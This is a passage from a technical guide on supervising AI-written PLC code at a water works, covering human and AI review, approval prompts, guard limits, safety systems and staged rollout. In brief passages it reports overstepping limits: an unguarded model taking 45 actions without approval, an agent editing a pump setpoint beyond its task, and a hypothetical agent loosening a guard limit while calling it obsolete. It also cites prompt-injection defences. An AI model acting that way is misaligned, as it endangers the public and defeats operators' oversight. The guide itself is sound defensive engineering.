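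The clearest figures on over-trust come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level reached without help. According to the same review, people defer to the AI more when its output is hard to verify, and its explanations don't reliably help.

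Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests why code review may be prone to the same problem. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand must understand it first, or the change won't work. Nothing forces reviewers to understand an AI-written change that has already passed its tests, so they can approve it while mistakenly believing they understand it. The process engineer's two hand-calculated doses partly restore the need to understand the change before approving it.

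### Approving a plan, an action or a finished change

A person can step in at three points while an agent works:

| Approval of | What the person can judge | What can get past |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | Scope and assumptions, such as which block the agent may edit and which unit the meter uses | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Each action | One command or one download | Harm that builds up over several steps, and prompts that people have stopped reading |
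| The finished change | The whole difference, with its test results | Faults in a change too large to read |

Approving the plan is quick and gives some protection against prompt injection. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that if an agent finalizes its plan before reading outside material, instructions hidden in that material can't add steps to the plan. The material can still corrupt the data passed from one step to the next, so an approved plan doesn't guarantee a sound result.

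Asking a person to approve each action works badly when there are many. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

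Better prompts help, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found with 80 unpaid volunteers who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless, but earlier steps have filled it with raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

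| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

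Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of the last step, from the log to a stated consequence, is uncertain because the adjusted estimate was a 7.9 percentage point drop in unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A plant can easily write approval prompts that describe what the code will do. "Load DosePump into PLC-2?" gives the approver almost nothing to judge, while "At 20 liters a second, the pump will inject 0.2 liters an hour instead of 0.72" makes a unit error hard to miss. The figures must come from the test log, not the agent.

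For Job B, a sensible arrangement is for a person to approve the plan, let the agent work in the sandbox without asking for approval, and then review the finished change in full. The sandbox limits the harm an individual command can do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, similarly lets its agents read freely and edit the project's own folders without asking, but requires a person's approval before they write elsewhere in the user's home directory or submit a job.

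The reviewer should also compare the finished change with the approved plan. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. If the plan named one block and the agent edited two, the reviewer should send the package back.

### More code than anyone can read

Bun had 535,496 lines of code before the translation, and Sumner supervised the agents for 11 days. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read those lines. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read at the same rate.

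Sumner didn't try to read all the code. Two AI reviewers checked each piece, and the main evidence of correctness was an existing test suite with more than a million assertions. When something went wrong, he corrected the agents' instructions instead of individual lines of code, and before merging he confirmed that the tests were actually running. This worked because the old program already defined the correct behavior. A new dosing program has no such reference, and few plants have a test suite of that size.

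Most PLC changes are probably much smaller. Job B, with its alarms, might come to 60 lines, which take 9 minutes to read at the same speed. Reading is a small part of the work on a change this size, and looking up the flow meter's datasheet may take longer. For comparison, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a median change of 189 lines, or about 28 minutes of reading, in an October 2026 collection of reviews from open-source projects.

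The volume of code becomes a problem for a plant when an agent generates a whole project from a description of a machine. A 20,000-line project takes 50 hours to read once. The plant's engineers can ask for the project in parts that each take no more than an hour to read, starting with the blocks that write to outputs. They can also require library blocks that engineers have already reviewed, so that only the connections between them are new. If neither is possible and nobody has 50 hours to read the code, the plant isn't ready to run the project.

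### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a change and lists possible faults. These tools have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes with known bugs. The best one named the bug among its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for a model released about five months earlier. Newer models may do better. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on one company's private code, partly because more of those bugs depended on knowledge from outside the change. On the smaller benchmark in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. The paper recommends using AI to assist human reviewers but not to decide what gets merged.

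*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. An agent can keep the full file, its history and all the tests in view, and it reads with the same care at any hour. That helps it find a reversed condition on line 900, but it helps less when the reviewer needs a fact that isn't in any file.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a very small experiment in which Claude reviewed five Python functions with textbook bugs and found every bug in every run. On functions whose bugs could only be found with unwritten knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One of these functions calculated a rate with the wrong formula, and in all five runs Claude raised a side issue but accepted the wrong formula. A panel of four models from three families showed the same wide range. The flow meter's unit is also unwritten knowledge until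 someone adds the datasheet to the package.

People and AI reviewers seem to have different strengths. In *PROBE* (2026), 10.8 percent of the bugs that human maintainers had fixed appeared only in particular environments, compared with 0.7 percent of those that agents found. The agents mostly found logic errors triggered by particular inputs. For a plant, this suggests using AI to search the logic for errors and people to think about wiring, equipment and operators.

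Test results make AI reviewers more useful. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) found that five of six AI reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer correct changes when they had evidence from running the code. The most common defects were omissions, such as a missing check. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't see what is absent, so both people and AI should find the code for each item in the requirement.

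The AI's comments can also narrow a person's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted faults, and some of these reviews started from an AI-written one. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the AI reviews led developers to find more minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The human reviewer should therefore list their own concerns before reading the AI's.

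In Sumner's setup, the AI reviewer saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. This is also worth copying, but a plant should give the reviewer the requirement and the test results too, and preferably use a different model from the one that wrote the code. Any correction the reviewer proposes has to go through the same gates as every other edit.

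### How gates combine

Suppose 1,000 faulty programs reach three gates, perhaps a test, an AI reviewer and a person, and each gate misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the first gate lets through 200, the second 40 and the third 8:

```
0.2 * 0.2 * 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent
```

If all three gates miss the same 200 programs, the second and third add nothing, and 20 percent get through. Most real combinations lie somewhere in between. Say that 100 of the 1,000 faults lie in a blind spot that all three gates share. Each gate then misses those 100 and another 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine:

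```
100 + 900 * (1/9) * (1/9) * (1/9) = about 101
```

About 10 percent of the faulty programs therefore get through, nearly all because of the shared blind spot. A fourth gate with the same blind spot would stop only about one more program. A fourth gate that misses 20 percent of faults, both inside and outside the blind spot, would let about 20 programs through.

Gates that rely on the same source of information tend to miss the same errors. When a model misread the sensor X22 in PLCWorld, the program and its formal properties contained the same mistake. For Job B, the tests, the AI reviewer and the control engineer may all rely on one signal list that gives the wrong unit. Adding a technician who measures the pump's output and compares it with an independent flow reading is much better than adding a second AI reviewer with the same list.

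The planted faults that test the automatic checks can also show how much the gates overlap in what they miss. Every faulty copy has to go through every gate, even if an earlier gate has already caught it, because otherwise the test can't show which faults two gates both miss. If each of three gates misses 20 of 100 planted faults, and the misses are independent, about one fault should get past all three. If 10 do, the gates tend to miss the same kinds of faults, and those 10 show which kinds.

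### Where to spend human attention

Some people argue that a person must approve everything an AI writes. This keeps someone accountable, and nobody has to know in advance which changes are dangerous. For example, Job A, the weekly energy report, looked harmless until an agent added a line that changed the well pump's start level.

The opposing view is that reviewers have limited time and should spend most of it on the changes that could do the most harm. Suppose an engineer has 10 hours a week for reviews and receives 40 reporting scripts and 2 PLC changes. Dividing the time equally gives each item about 14 minutes. If the engineer spends 2 minutes on each script instead, each PLC change gets more than 4 hours.

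The second view seems stronger, provided that jobs are sorted by their permissions. Two minutes of review is enough for Job A because its account is read-only. For classes 1 and 2 in the five-class scheme, a person can check some of the results and read a random sample of the scripts. Everything in classes 3 to 5 should still have a named approver, and PLC logic and safety logic should have the full set of reviewers.

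Yang and colleagues recommend matching the review effort to the complexity of the change. In a plant, the effort should depend first on the possible consequences, because the core of Job B is only one line of arithmetic and would get little review if judged by complexity alone.

Review can become less thorough without anyone deciding to weaken it. Easily measured signs include approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the code, months without a rejection, and comments only about names and layout. The plant can also test reviewers by occasionally adding a deliberate fault to the code they review, if they have agreed to such tests in principle. The faulty copy must carry no valid signature, so that nobody can load it into a controller even if a reviewer approves it.

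## Limits enforced while the plant runs

Some faulty programs will pass every test and every reviewer, so a plant also needs limits that act while the program runs. Suppose the water works has diluted its chlorine solution to 10 grams per liter, a tenth of the earlier strength, and treats between 20 and 120 cubic meters of water an hour. To meet the target of 1 gram per cubic meter, Job B, the change to the dosing pump, should make the pump inject between 2 and 12 liters an hour. At a flow of 110 cubic meters an hour, the correct dose is 11 liters an hour.

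A misplaced decimal point in the approved program sets the solution strength to 1.0 instead of 10.0, so the formula requests 110 liters an hour instead of 11.

### Three limits on the dose

The plant allows a dose of 2 to 12 liters an hour, a change of at most 1 liter an hour per minute, and a total of 200 liters a day. A short guard block, written by a person, enforces all three. It runs once a second, reads the AI-written program's `Request`, and is the only code that writes to the pump:

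```
Rate := LIMIT(2.0, Request, 12.0);
Rate := LIMIT(Last - 1.0/60.0, Rate, Last + 1.0/60.0);
IF Total >= 200.0 OR NOT WaterFlowing OR TankLow THEN
    Rate := 0.0;
END_IF;
Total := Total + Rate / 3600.0;
Last := Rate;
PumpRate := Rate;
```

`LIMIT` returns its middle argument if that lies between the other two, and otherwise returns whichever of those two is nearer. Suppose the pump is running correctly at 11 liters an hour when the faulty version starts at midnight. In the first second, the range limit cuts the request from 110 to 12, and the rate limit cuts that to 11.017. After a minute the pump reaches 12 and stays there.

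The table shows what each limit would do alone, on a day when the plant treats 1,500 cubic meters of water and needs 150 liters of solution. The flow stays at 110 for the first two hours.

| Limits in force | Dose after 10 minutes (liters an hour) | Rest of the day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | About 1,500 liters, ten times too much |
| Range only | 12 | The pump stays at 12, for a total of 288 liters |
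| Rate of change only | 21 | The dose reaches ten times the correct level in just over an hour and a half |
| Daily total only | 110 | The pump stops after 1 hour 49 minutes, at 200 liters |
| All three | 12 | The pump stops at 4:40 p.m., at 200 liters |

The range limit alone permits 288 liters because it checks each request separately. With the wrong strength, the formula always requests at least 20 liters an hour, even at the lowest flow, and the guard reduces every request to 12, which is within the permitted range. Over 24 hours this adds up to 288 liters, nearly twice the amount needed to treat the water.

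The daily total catches this, but stopping the pump lets water leave without chlorine. An alarm at 160 liters would sound at 1:20 p.m. and give the operators more than three hours to find the cause.

The guard keeps the total itself, so loading a new version of Job B doesn't reset it. Running the guard once a second instead of on every 10-millisecond scan also keeps small additions from being lost to rounding. Above 128 liters, a 32-bit `REAL` can only increase in steps of about 0.000015. At 2 liters an hour, each scan would add less than half a step, so the total would stop rising while the pump kept running.

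### Permitted writes, interlocks and watchdogs

A list of permitted writes specifies which values software outside the controller may change. At the water works, the SCADA server might be allowed to change only the target dose and the well pump's start level. Each value also needs a range. In the earlier example, an agent added a line to Job A that set the start level to zero, and the tank emptied. If Job A went through the SCADA server, the list alone would permit that write, but a range of 1.5 to 2.5 meters would reject the zero.

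PERA's *Secure PLC programming*, a summary of 20 coding practices for controllers, says to check such values in the PLC as well as on the operator's screen. A script that writes directly to the controller bypasses the screen's checks. Dale Peterson's *its out top 20 secure plc coding practices* (2021) argues that this practice would have prevented the 2021 incident at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. Someone raised the setpoint for lye from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator noticed and changed it back. Whether an intruder or an employee did it remains disputed, but a range check would have stopped the command in either case.

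A controller can also accept a write that has no lasting effect. *PLCBench* notes that the value may be irrelevant to the process, or the control logic may overwrite it.

An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. The guard has two interlocks, which stop the pump when no water is flowing or when the solution tank is low. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes interlocks from trips. A trip acts after a reading crosses a limit, for instance by stopping the pump when chlorine in the water reaches 3 grams per cubic meter. An interlock releases by itself once its condition holds again, but a trip should normally stay in force until a person resets it, because the cause may still be there.

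A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working program keeps restarting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the controller stops the program. PLCs have one for the whole scan, but it won't trip if the scan continues without running the dosing block. To detect this, the engineer can have the block add 1 to a counter each time it runs, and have the guard raise a fault if the counter hasn't changed for two seconds. A watchdog doesn't check whether the values are right, so it wouldn't catch the faulty version of Job B, which requests 110 liters an hour on time.

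When a watchdog stops the controller, a setting in the output card determines what the outputs do. Many cards can either switch their outputs off or hold the last value. If the dosing pump's card holds the last value, the pump keeps injecting chlorine with no program in control, so the engineer should choose the setting deliberately and test it on the bench.

### Falling back to a simple controller

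Turning a request for 110 into a dose of 12 keeps a broken program in charge. The guard could instead treat an impossible request as evidence of a fault and hand control to a simpler program that the plant already trusts. For Job B, that could be the old fixed dose, which comes to 7.2 liters an hour with the diluted solution:

```
IF Request < 1.0 OR Request > 15.0 OR Stale THEN
    UseFallback := TRUE;
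END_IF;
IF UseFallback THEN
    Wanted := 7.2;
ELSE
    Wanted := Request;
END_IF;
```

`Stale` is the fault from the counter check. These lines go before the guard's limits, and the first limit then uses `Wanted` in place of `Request`. The thresholds are slightly wider than the permitted range, so a brief rounding error doesn't trigger the switch. `UseFallback` stays on until a person resets it.

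With the misplaced decimal, the switch happens in the first second. The pump slows to 7.2 liters an hour over about four minutes and uses 173 liters in a day, so it never reaches the daily limit or stops. The water gets between 0.6 and 3.6 grams of chlorine per cubic meter, depending on the flow. Dosing this way is crude, but the operators know how the old setting behaves.

Computer scientists call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. It works only if the simple controller takes over while it can still recover. For example, it must take over the well pump early enough to keep the tank from overflowing.

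CISA recommends a similar arrangement for AI that runs inside a plant. Operators should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, and any process that AI supports should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills for manual operation. Staff who haven't set a dosing pump by hand for two years could lose that skill too, so the water works should deliberately switch to the fallback every few months and have an operator run the pump manually for an hour.

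### What "deterministic" promises

Engineers call these limits deterministic because the same inputs and settings always give the same result. If a program requests 110, the guard reduces it to 12 every time, whoever wrote the program. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) uses "deterministic" in this sense and adds that it doesn't imply the inputs are certain.

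The rule can still be wrong. Suppose the plant goes back to the stronger solution of 100 grams per liter, and someone updates Job B but forgets to update the guard. At a flow of 72 cubic meters an hour, the correct dose is now 0.72 liters an hour. Job B calculates this correctly, but the guard raises it to its minimum of 2 liters an hour, so the water continuously gets 2.8 grams per cubic meter instead of 1.

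The rate limit can also do harm. When the flow drops quickly from 110 to 30, the correct dose drops from 11 to 3, but the guard takes eight minutes to bring the dose down. At first, the water gets almost four times its target dose. The plant could limit only increases, but then a faulty program could cut the dose to 2 at once. The process engineer has to decide whether overdosing or underdosing is worse.

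A guard that perfectly enforces a bad specification will cause the same accident each time, and using a model to write code faster doesn't improve the specification. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the main cause of 44 percent of the 34 control system incidents in one analysis. Changes after commissioning came next, at 20 percent. The sample is small, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) dates the analysis to 1995, although HSE considers the findings still valid.

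### How limits fail

Engineers often set limits too wide because a wide limit never interferes with operation. If an engineer copies the range from the pump's nameplate, say 0 to 150 liters an hour, the request for 110 passes. Engineers should instead calculate the range from the process by multiplying the lowest and highest flow by the target and dividing by the strength. They can then use a year of historian data to check how often the limit would have acted on correct doses. HSE also asks for adequate margins between normal operation, the safe limits and the protection settings. Someone should test the finished limit by requesting 12.1 on a test controller and checking that the output is 12.

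If the flow meter sticks, the interlock on `WaterFlowing` may fail, but the range and the daily total still hold because they don't depend on the meter. The total adds up only what the guard commanded, however, and a badly adjusted pump may inject more. PERA's list recommends cross-checking different measurements, and here the level in the solution tank serves as the second measurement. If the guard has counted 100 liters since the last refill but the tank has lost 130, an alarm should sound. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output with alternative sensors, including their own senses. At a water works, an operator can measure chlorine with a hand-held test kit.

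Commands can also be harmless one at a time and harmful together. At a flow of 20 cubic meters an hour, a dose of 12 liters an hour is inside the range, and the pump can reach it without breaking the rate limit. The water then gets 6 grams per cubic meter, six times the target. The remedy is a limit on the combination, with a copy of the solution strength that belongs to the guard and not to Job B:

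```
Rate := LIMIT(0.5 * Flow / GuardStrength, Rate, 1.5 * Flow / GuardStrength);
```

This limit keeps the chlorine between half and one and a half times the target. It also helps with the opposite error, a request for 1.1 instead of 11, which the fixed range would only raise to 2. It depends on the flow meter, so the fixed range is still needed.

The order and timing of commands also need limits. A program that starts and stops the well pump every 20 seconds issues only allowed commands, but repeated starts can overheat the motor. A minimum rest time between starts prevents this. For safety programs, the second edition of IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, requires designers to identify and avoid dangerous states that the program itself can create. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) gives the example of closing two gas valves at the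 same time. The coding practices in Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'* include checking paired inputs and outputs, such as the open and close commands of one valve. A model checker can search for dangerous command sequences before release, and run-time limits guard against any it misses.

An agent may be able to change the limit. Suppose operators complain that the dose is stuck at 12, and someone asks an agent to fix it. If the guard is in the project the agent is editing, the quickest fix is to change `12.0` to `120.0`, and the agent may describe this as removing an obsolete restriction. The guard should therefore be in a separate controller, or at least in a password-protected block that never enters the sandbox. The plant can also record the guard's checksum, a fingerprint like the one on Job B's package, and raise an alarm if the checksum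 changes. Dark Reading's list includes checksums for this purpose.

A physical limit is better still. A pump that can't deliver more than 12 liters an hour enforces the upper limit without any code. A small supply tank that staff fill with 200 liters each morning limits the daily total in the same way. HSE says that protective measures should favor simple technology over complex, and neither the pump nor the tank has a setting that an agent could edit. Both need checking when the plant changes the strength of its solution.

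Finally, people switch off limits that interrupt their work. On a hot day the town might use 2,100 cubic meters of water, which needs 210 liters of solution, and the guard would stop a correct program late in the evening. An operator who has been through this twice may raise the limit to 999 and forget to change it back. HSE's *Maintenance error* lists disconnected safety features and incorrect setpoints among common maintenance failures.

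The first remedy is to correct the limit, using the busiest days on record. When staff do need a bypass, it should end by itself:

```
BypassTimer(IN := BypassKey, PT := T#2h);
BypassActive := BypassKey AND NOT BypassTimer.Q;
```

The bypass expires after two hours, even if the key is still turned. Derbyshire reports that the second edition of IEC 61511 requires a plant to set a maximum time that a safety system may be bypassed and to provide other protection during the bypass. For the dosing pump, an operator could measure the chlorine by hand every half hour. The standard also requires plants to identify spare parts and keep them available, because a bypass often lasts until a replacement sensor arrives.

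### A separate safety instrumented system

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process, so that it still works if the ordinary controller fails or runs the wrong program.

IEC 61511 is derived from IEC 61508. The series that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of its main part, with an amendment from 2017. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) explains why the standard normally separates control from safety:

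- One fault is less likely to disable both.
- Engineers can change the control program without touching the protection.
- Assessors can validate the safety system more easily.
- Changes to control functions or data can't affect the safety system, which also makes it easier to secure.
- The plant needs less analysis to show that both systems are sound.

The second reason matters more with coding agents. The Association notes that control programs change far more often than safety programs, and agents will probably widen the difference.

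Vendors combine the two systems to different degrees. The first three columns follow the Association's account, and the last applies it to AI-written code.

| Arrangement | What the systems share | How common in 2017 | Risk from an agent working on the control program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing | Traditional | It has no path to the safety program |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | Traditional | Bad values may cross the link |
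| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation and its software | Increasingly common | Only passwords and firewalls keep it out |
| Common | The controller itself | Rare | A fault or a bad download may affect both |

Shared hardware can comply with the standard. Vendors build different processors or software into one product, and outside bodies certify the result. But the certification covers only the product, not how a particular plant uses it. The Association says that independence is harder to demonstrate when control and safety code run in the same controller, and that doing so may need significant extra measures.

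Shared engineering software is the more immediate problem for a plant that uses agents. If one workstation can open both projects, an agent running there may need only a password to reach the safety controllers, and Triton showed what intruders can do once they have that access. The Association describes access protection as a normal safeguard against accidental changes and mentions separate workstations as an option, but a plant with agents should require them. The Association also prefers separate teams, documents and test procedures, and by the same reasoning, one model shouldn't work on both systems.

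According to Derbyshire, the standard credits an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If an ordinary control system also caused the problem, the plant may count only one such layer of protection for that chain of events. The range, rate and total limits on Job B therefore count together as one layer at most. Even that seems too much credit if the limits run in the same PLC as Job B, since one hardware fault could disable both.

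Under HSE's figures, a plant may claim at best one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for an ordinary control system. Adding a layer that cuts the risk tenfold extends this to about 114 years. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, so an independent alarm with a trained operator could extend it further, to about 1,140 years. If the hazard study requires a longer interval, the plant needs a safety instrumented system or a physical safeguard. These figures are upper limits on what a plant may claim, and nobody has measured the dangerous failure rate of AI-written dosing programs.

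Control code also needs care when the plant has a good safety system. Suppose the safety system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once in 10 years, an accident happens about every 1,000 years. If badly tested programs trigger it every month, an accident happens about every 8 years. For this reason, HSE says that designers have to consider the failure rate of ordinary controls.

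A small water works may not need a full safety instrumented system. A second chlorine analyzer with its own relay could cut power to the dosing pump when chlorine reaches 3 grams per cubic meter, without going through a PLC. HSE's advice on independence covers shared services as well as shared electronics, so the second analyzer needs its own sample pipe in case a blockage in a shared one leaves both analyzers measuring old water. The relay also has no program to change, whereas any later change to a programmable safety system needs full validation and a proof test, according to Derbyshire.

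### A power-grid assistant that can't calculate or act

Job B's model is no longer connected when its program runs. Some plants will want a model that stays connected and answers operators' questions, and a guard can surround that model too. Mylonas and colleagues built such an assistant for a digital twin (a computer model that uses real measurements) of the Greek transmission grid.

The language model can produce only two things: a request to use a tool or a final answer. Software outside the model treats both as data and never executes them as code. It handles a tool request in this order:

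1. It rejects any tool that isn't on a list of nine.
2. It checks the arguments, such as whether a date exists.
3. If the tool has side effects, it holds the request and shows it to the operator. Approval creates no general permission. It applies to that tool with those exact arguments, works once, and by default expires after five minutes.
4. It runs the tool, and conventional software does all the calculation.
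5. It gives the model a summary in which each number has a label, such as F1.

The model's answer may refer to a value by its label, such as F1. Software outside the model fills in the value with its unit, time and source, and withholds any answer in which the model has written a number itself. The software also limits the number of steps per question.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Some tasks contained attacks, such as hidden instructions in the grid data. Each model completed 90 to 94 percent of its runs successfully, but no run broke any of the four rules: listed tools only, limited steps, approval for side effects, and no numbers from the model. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request that took about two seconds.

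Without the outside software, the same model carried out all 45 actions that required approval, although none had been approved. The data supported the numbers in only 39 percent of its answers. The model still chose tools almost as well as before, but nothing stopped it from acting without approval.

The rules didn't prevent wrong answers. In a separate set of 310 ordinary requests, one model used the wrong tool or arguments for 11. In some of these, it fetched a similar series, such as forecast generation instead of forecast demand. Every number in those answers was genuine and correctly labeled, so an operator could have noticed the mistake only by reading the label. In three other runs, the operator's request named two power lines, but the model proposed an action on only one. The approval rule held in all three because the software ran exactly what it had shown for approval. A test script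 approved the proposals in place of an operator, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the missing line.

The actions that required approval were also low-risk. They started forecasts and simulated the loss of a line, and none switched real equipment. A waterworks that copied the design could let a model propose a new target dose, have ordinary software calculate the resulting liters per hour, and show the operator that figure for approval. The approved value should still go through the guard in the PLC, which receives no information about whether a model was involved.

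## Releasing the code in stages and undoing it

After Job B, the change to the dosing pump, is approved, the water works can still introduce it in stages. Each stage adds a real operating condition that the previous one lacked, starting with the plant's own wiring and ending with unattended operation at night. The example keeps the diluted chlorine solution, so the correct dose in liters an hour is the flow in cubic meters an hour divided by ten. The old program injects a fixed 7.2 liters an hour, and the guard block can fall back to the same dose.

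### Five stages for Job B

The limits in the table are examples, and the process engineer would set the real ones.

| Stage | Start when | Watch | Stop if | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factory test | The approver has signed the package and the fingerprint matches | Doses, alarms and stored values, against results written in advance | Nobody can explain a result, or anyone edits the code | Anyone present |
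| 2. Site test, pump disconnected | Stage 1 passed; a tested backup exists; the spare pump is running by hand | Signals at the real terminals, alarms on the real screens | A terminal shows the wrong value, or the spare pump falters | Technician or operator |
| 3. Shadow running | Stage 2 passed; the new program's output reaches no equipment | Requested dose against flow divided by ten | They differ by 5 percent for a minute | Operator or control engineer |
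| 4. One unit under watch | Two clean weeks in stage 3; staff have practiced the way back | Analyzer, hand tests, solution tank level, guard's log | Chlorine stays below 0.5 or above 2 grams per cubic meter for 10 minutes, or the guard falls back | Operator on shift, without asking |
| 5. The rest | A clean month in stage 4, with the planned start-ups and faults included | The same signals, through ordinary alarms | One unit breaks a stage 4 limit | Any operator for one unit; the control engineer for all |

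For a new machine, the factory test is done at the supplier's workshop before delivery, with the buyer watching. Job B changes an existing plant, so its factory test uses the spare controller on the bench. The hardware-in-the-loop tests have already covered the program's behavior, so the factory test is mainly for checking the changeover. While an operator watches, the engineer runs the old program, loads the new one over it, and then reloads the old one.

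In the site test, the engineer loads the new version into PLC-2, the dosing controller, and a technician feeds a test current into its flow input. A current of 8 milliamps represents a flow of 36 cubic meters an hour, for which the dose should settle at 3.6 liters. The old program requests 7.2 liters at every flow, so this test would also reveal a controller that is still running the old program. A test at half scale, 12 milliamps, would not reveal this, because it represents 72 cubic meters an hour, for which the correct dose is also 7.2 liters.

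The engineer then reloads the old version into PLC-2, which is the first rehearsal of a rollback. Job B moves to the spare controller for shadow running, where it receives a copy of the live flow signal. Running it in PLC-2 would need less wiring but would change the program that is treating the water.

Shadow running works well for finding arithmetic errors. At 20 liters a second, the version with the unit error would request 2 liters an hour instead of 7.2, but the wrong dose would not reach the water. Shadow running is much worse for testing feedback, because the analyzer measures chlorine that the old program injected. At 120 cubic meters an hour, the fixed dose gives only 0.6 grams per cubic meter, so Job B may raise an alarm about a shortage that its own dose would have prevented.

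Shadow mode is a bigger problem for a program that corrects its dose from the analyzer, because the reading never responds to its corrections and the program keeps raising the dose. If the engineer connects it without clearing its memory, the pump receives the whole accumulated correction.

In stage 4, a utility with six similar stations would start with one, preferably one near its staff. The water works has only one dosing pump, so it restricts the hours and the flow instead. For the first week, Job B might control the pump only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and only at flows between 50 and 90 cubic meters an hour. An operator tests the water by hand every half hour. At 4 p.m. the operator returns the pump to the fixed dose, using a switch that needs no download. Restarting after an unplanned stop should be harder than stopping. The approver should have to agree, and the cause of the stop should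 be known.

At a utility with several stations, each station still needs its own site test before stage 5. If the first station's flow meter reports liters a second, a correct program multiplies the reading by 3.6 to convert it to cubic meters an hour. At a station whose meter already reports cubic meters an hour, the same program requests 3.6 times as much chlorine as it should.

### How long to watch

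Suppose a program fails in each run with probability `p`, and the runs are independent. The chance of `n` clean runs in a row is `(1 - p)^n`. The 95 percent limit is the value of `p` that makes this chance 5 percent:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = -3.0 (rounded)
p = 3/n, approximately, because ln(1 - p) is close to -p for small p
```

If a dairy runs 300 batches without a failure, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the code's failure rate is below 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the dairy would see 300 clean batches only about 5 percent of the time. With one failure in `n` runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n. If the engineer then fixes the code, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier batches tested a different program.

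A day is a reasonable run for a dosing pump because it includes the morning peak, the quiet hours and the midnight reset. Thirty clean days support a failure rate below about 10 percent, which still allows three bad days a month. Counting seconds instead of days doesn't help, because one clean day contains 86,400 seconds and so gives a limit of 3/86,400 failures per second, or three failures a day.

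The rule also applies only to conditions that occurred. For small counts, the exact limit, `1 - 0.05^(1/n)`, is more accurate than 3/n. A clean month at the water works might look like this:

| Condition | Times it occurred | Failure rate that the month can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Well pump starts | 90 | Up to 3% |
| Ordinary day | 30 | Up to 10% |
| Staff refill the solution tank | 4 | Up to 53% |
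| Power cut | 1 | Up to 95% |
| Flow above 110 cubic meters an hour | 0 | Up to 100% |
| Flow meter fails | 0 | Up to 100% |

This matters for AI-written code because, as Armenta warns, a generated program may work well in normal conditions and fail when an exception occurs. Exceptions can take a long time to occur on their own, but staff can cause some of them deliberately, for example by cutting the controller's power on a quiet morning or disconnecting the flow meter while an operator stands at the pump. For conditions they can't create, such as a hot day, they can still make sure someone is present the first time the flow passes 110.

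A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the analyzer was out of service for a week, that week doesn't count.

For Job B, two weeks in shadow and a month under watch seem reasonable, mainly because the guard limits the harm a failure can cause. Observation alone can't justify running a program whose first failure might kill someone. Showing that it fails on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years.

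### Changing a program while the controller runs

Engineers can usually load a program in two ways. A full download normally stops the controller and resets many of its variables. An online change replaces the code between two scans, and the new code starts with the old code's values for variables that exist in both versions, so dosing never stops. The details differ between vendors and controller models.

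Those values can cancel a correction. Suppose the engineer finds the misplaced decimal point from the earlier example and corrects the declaration:

```
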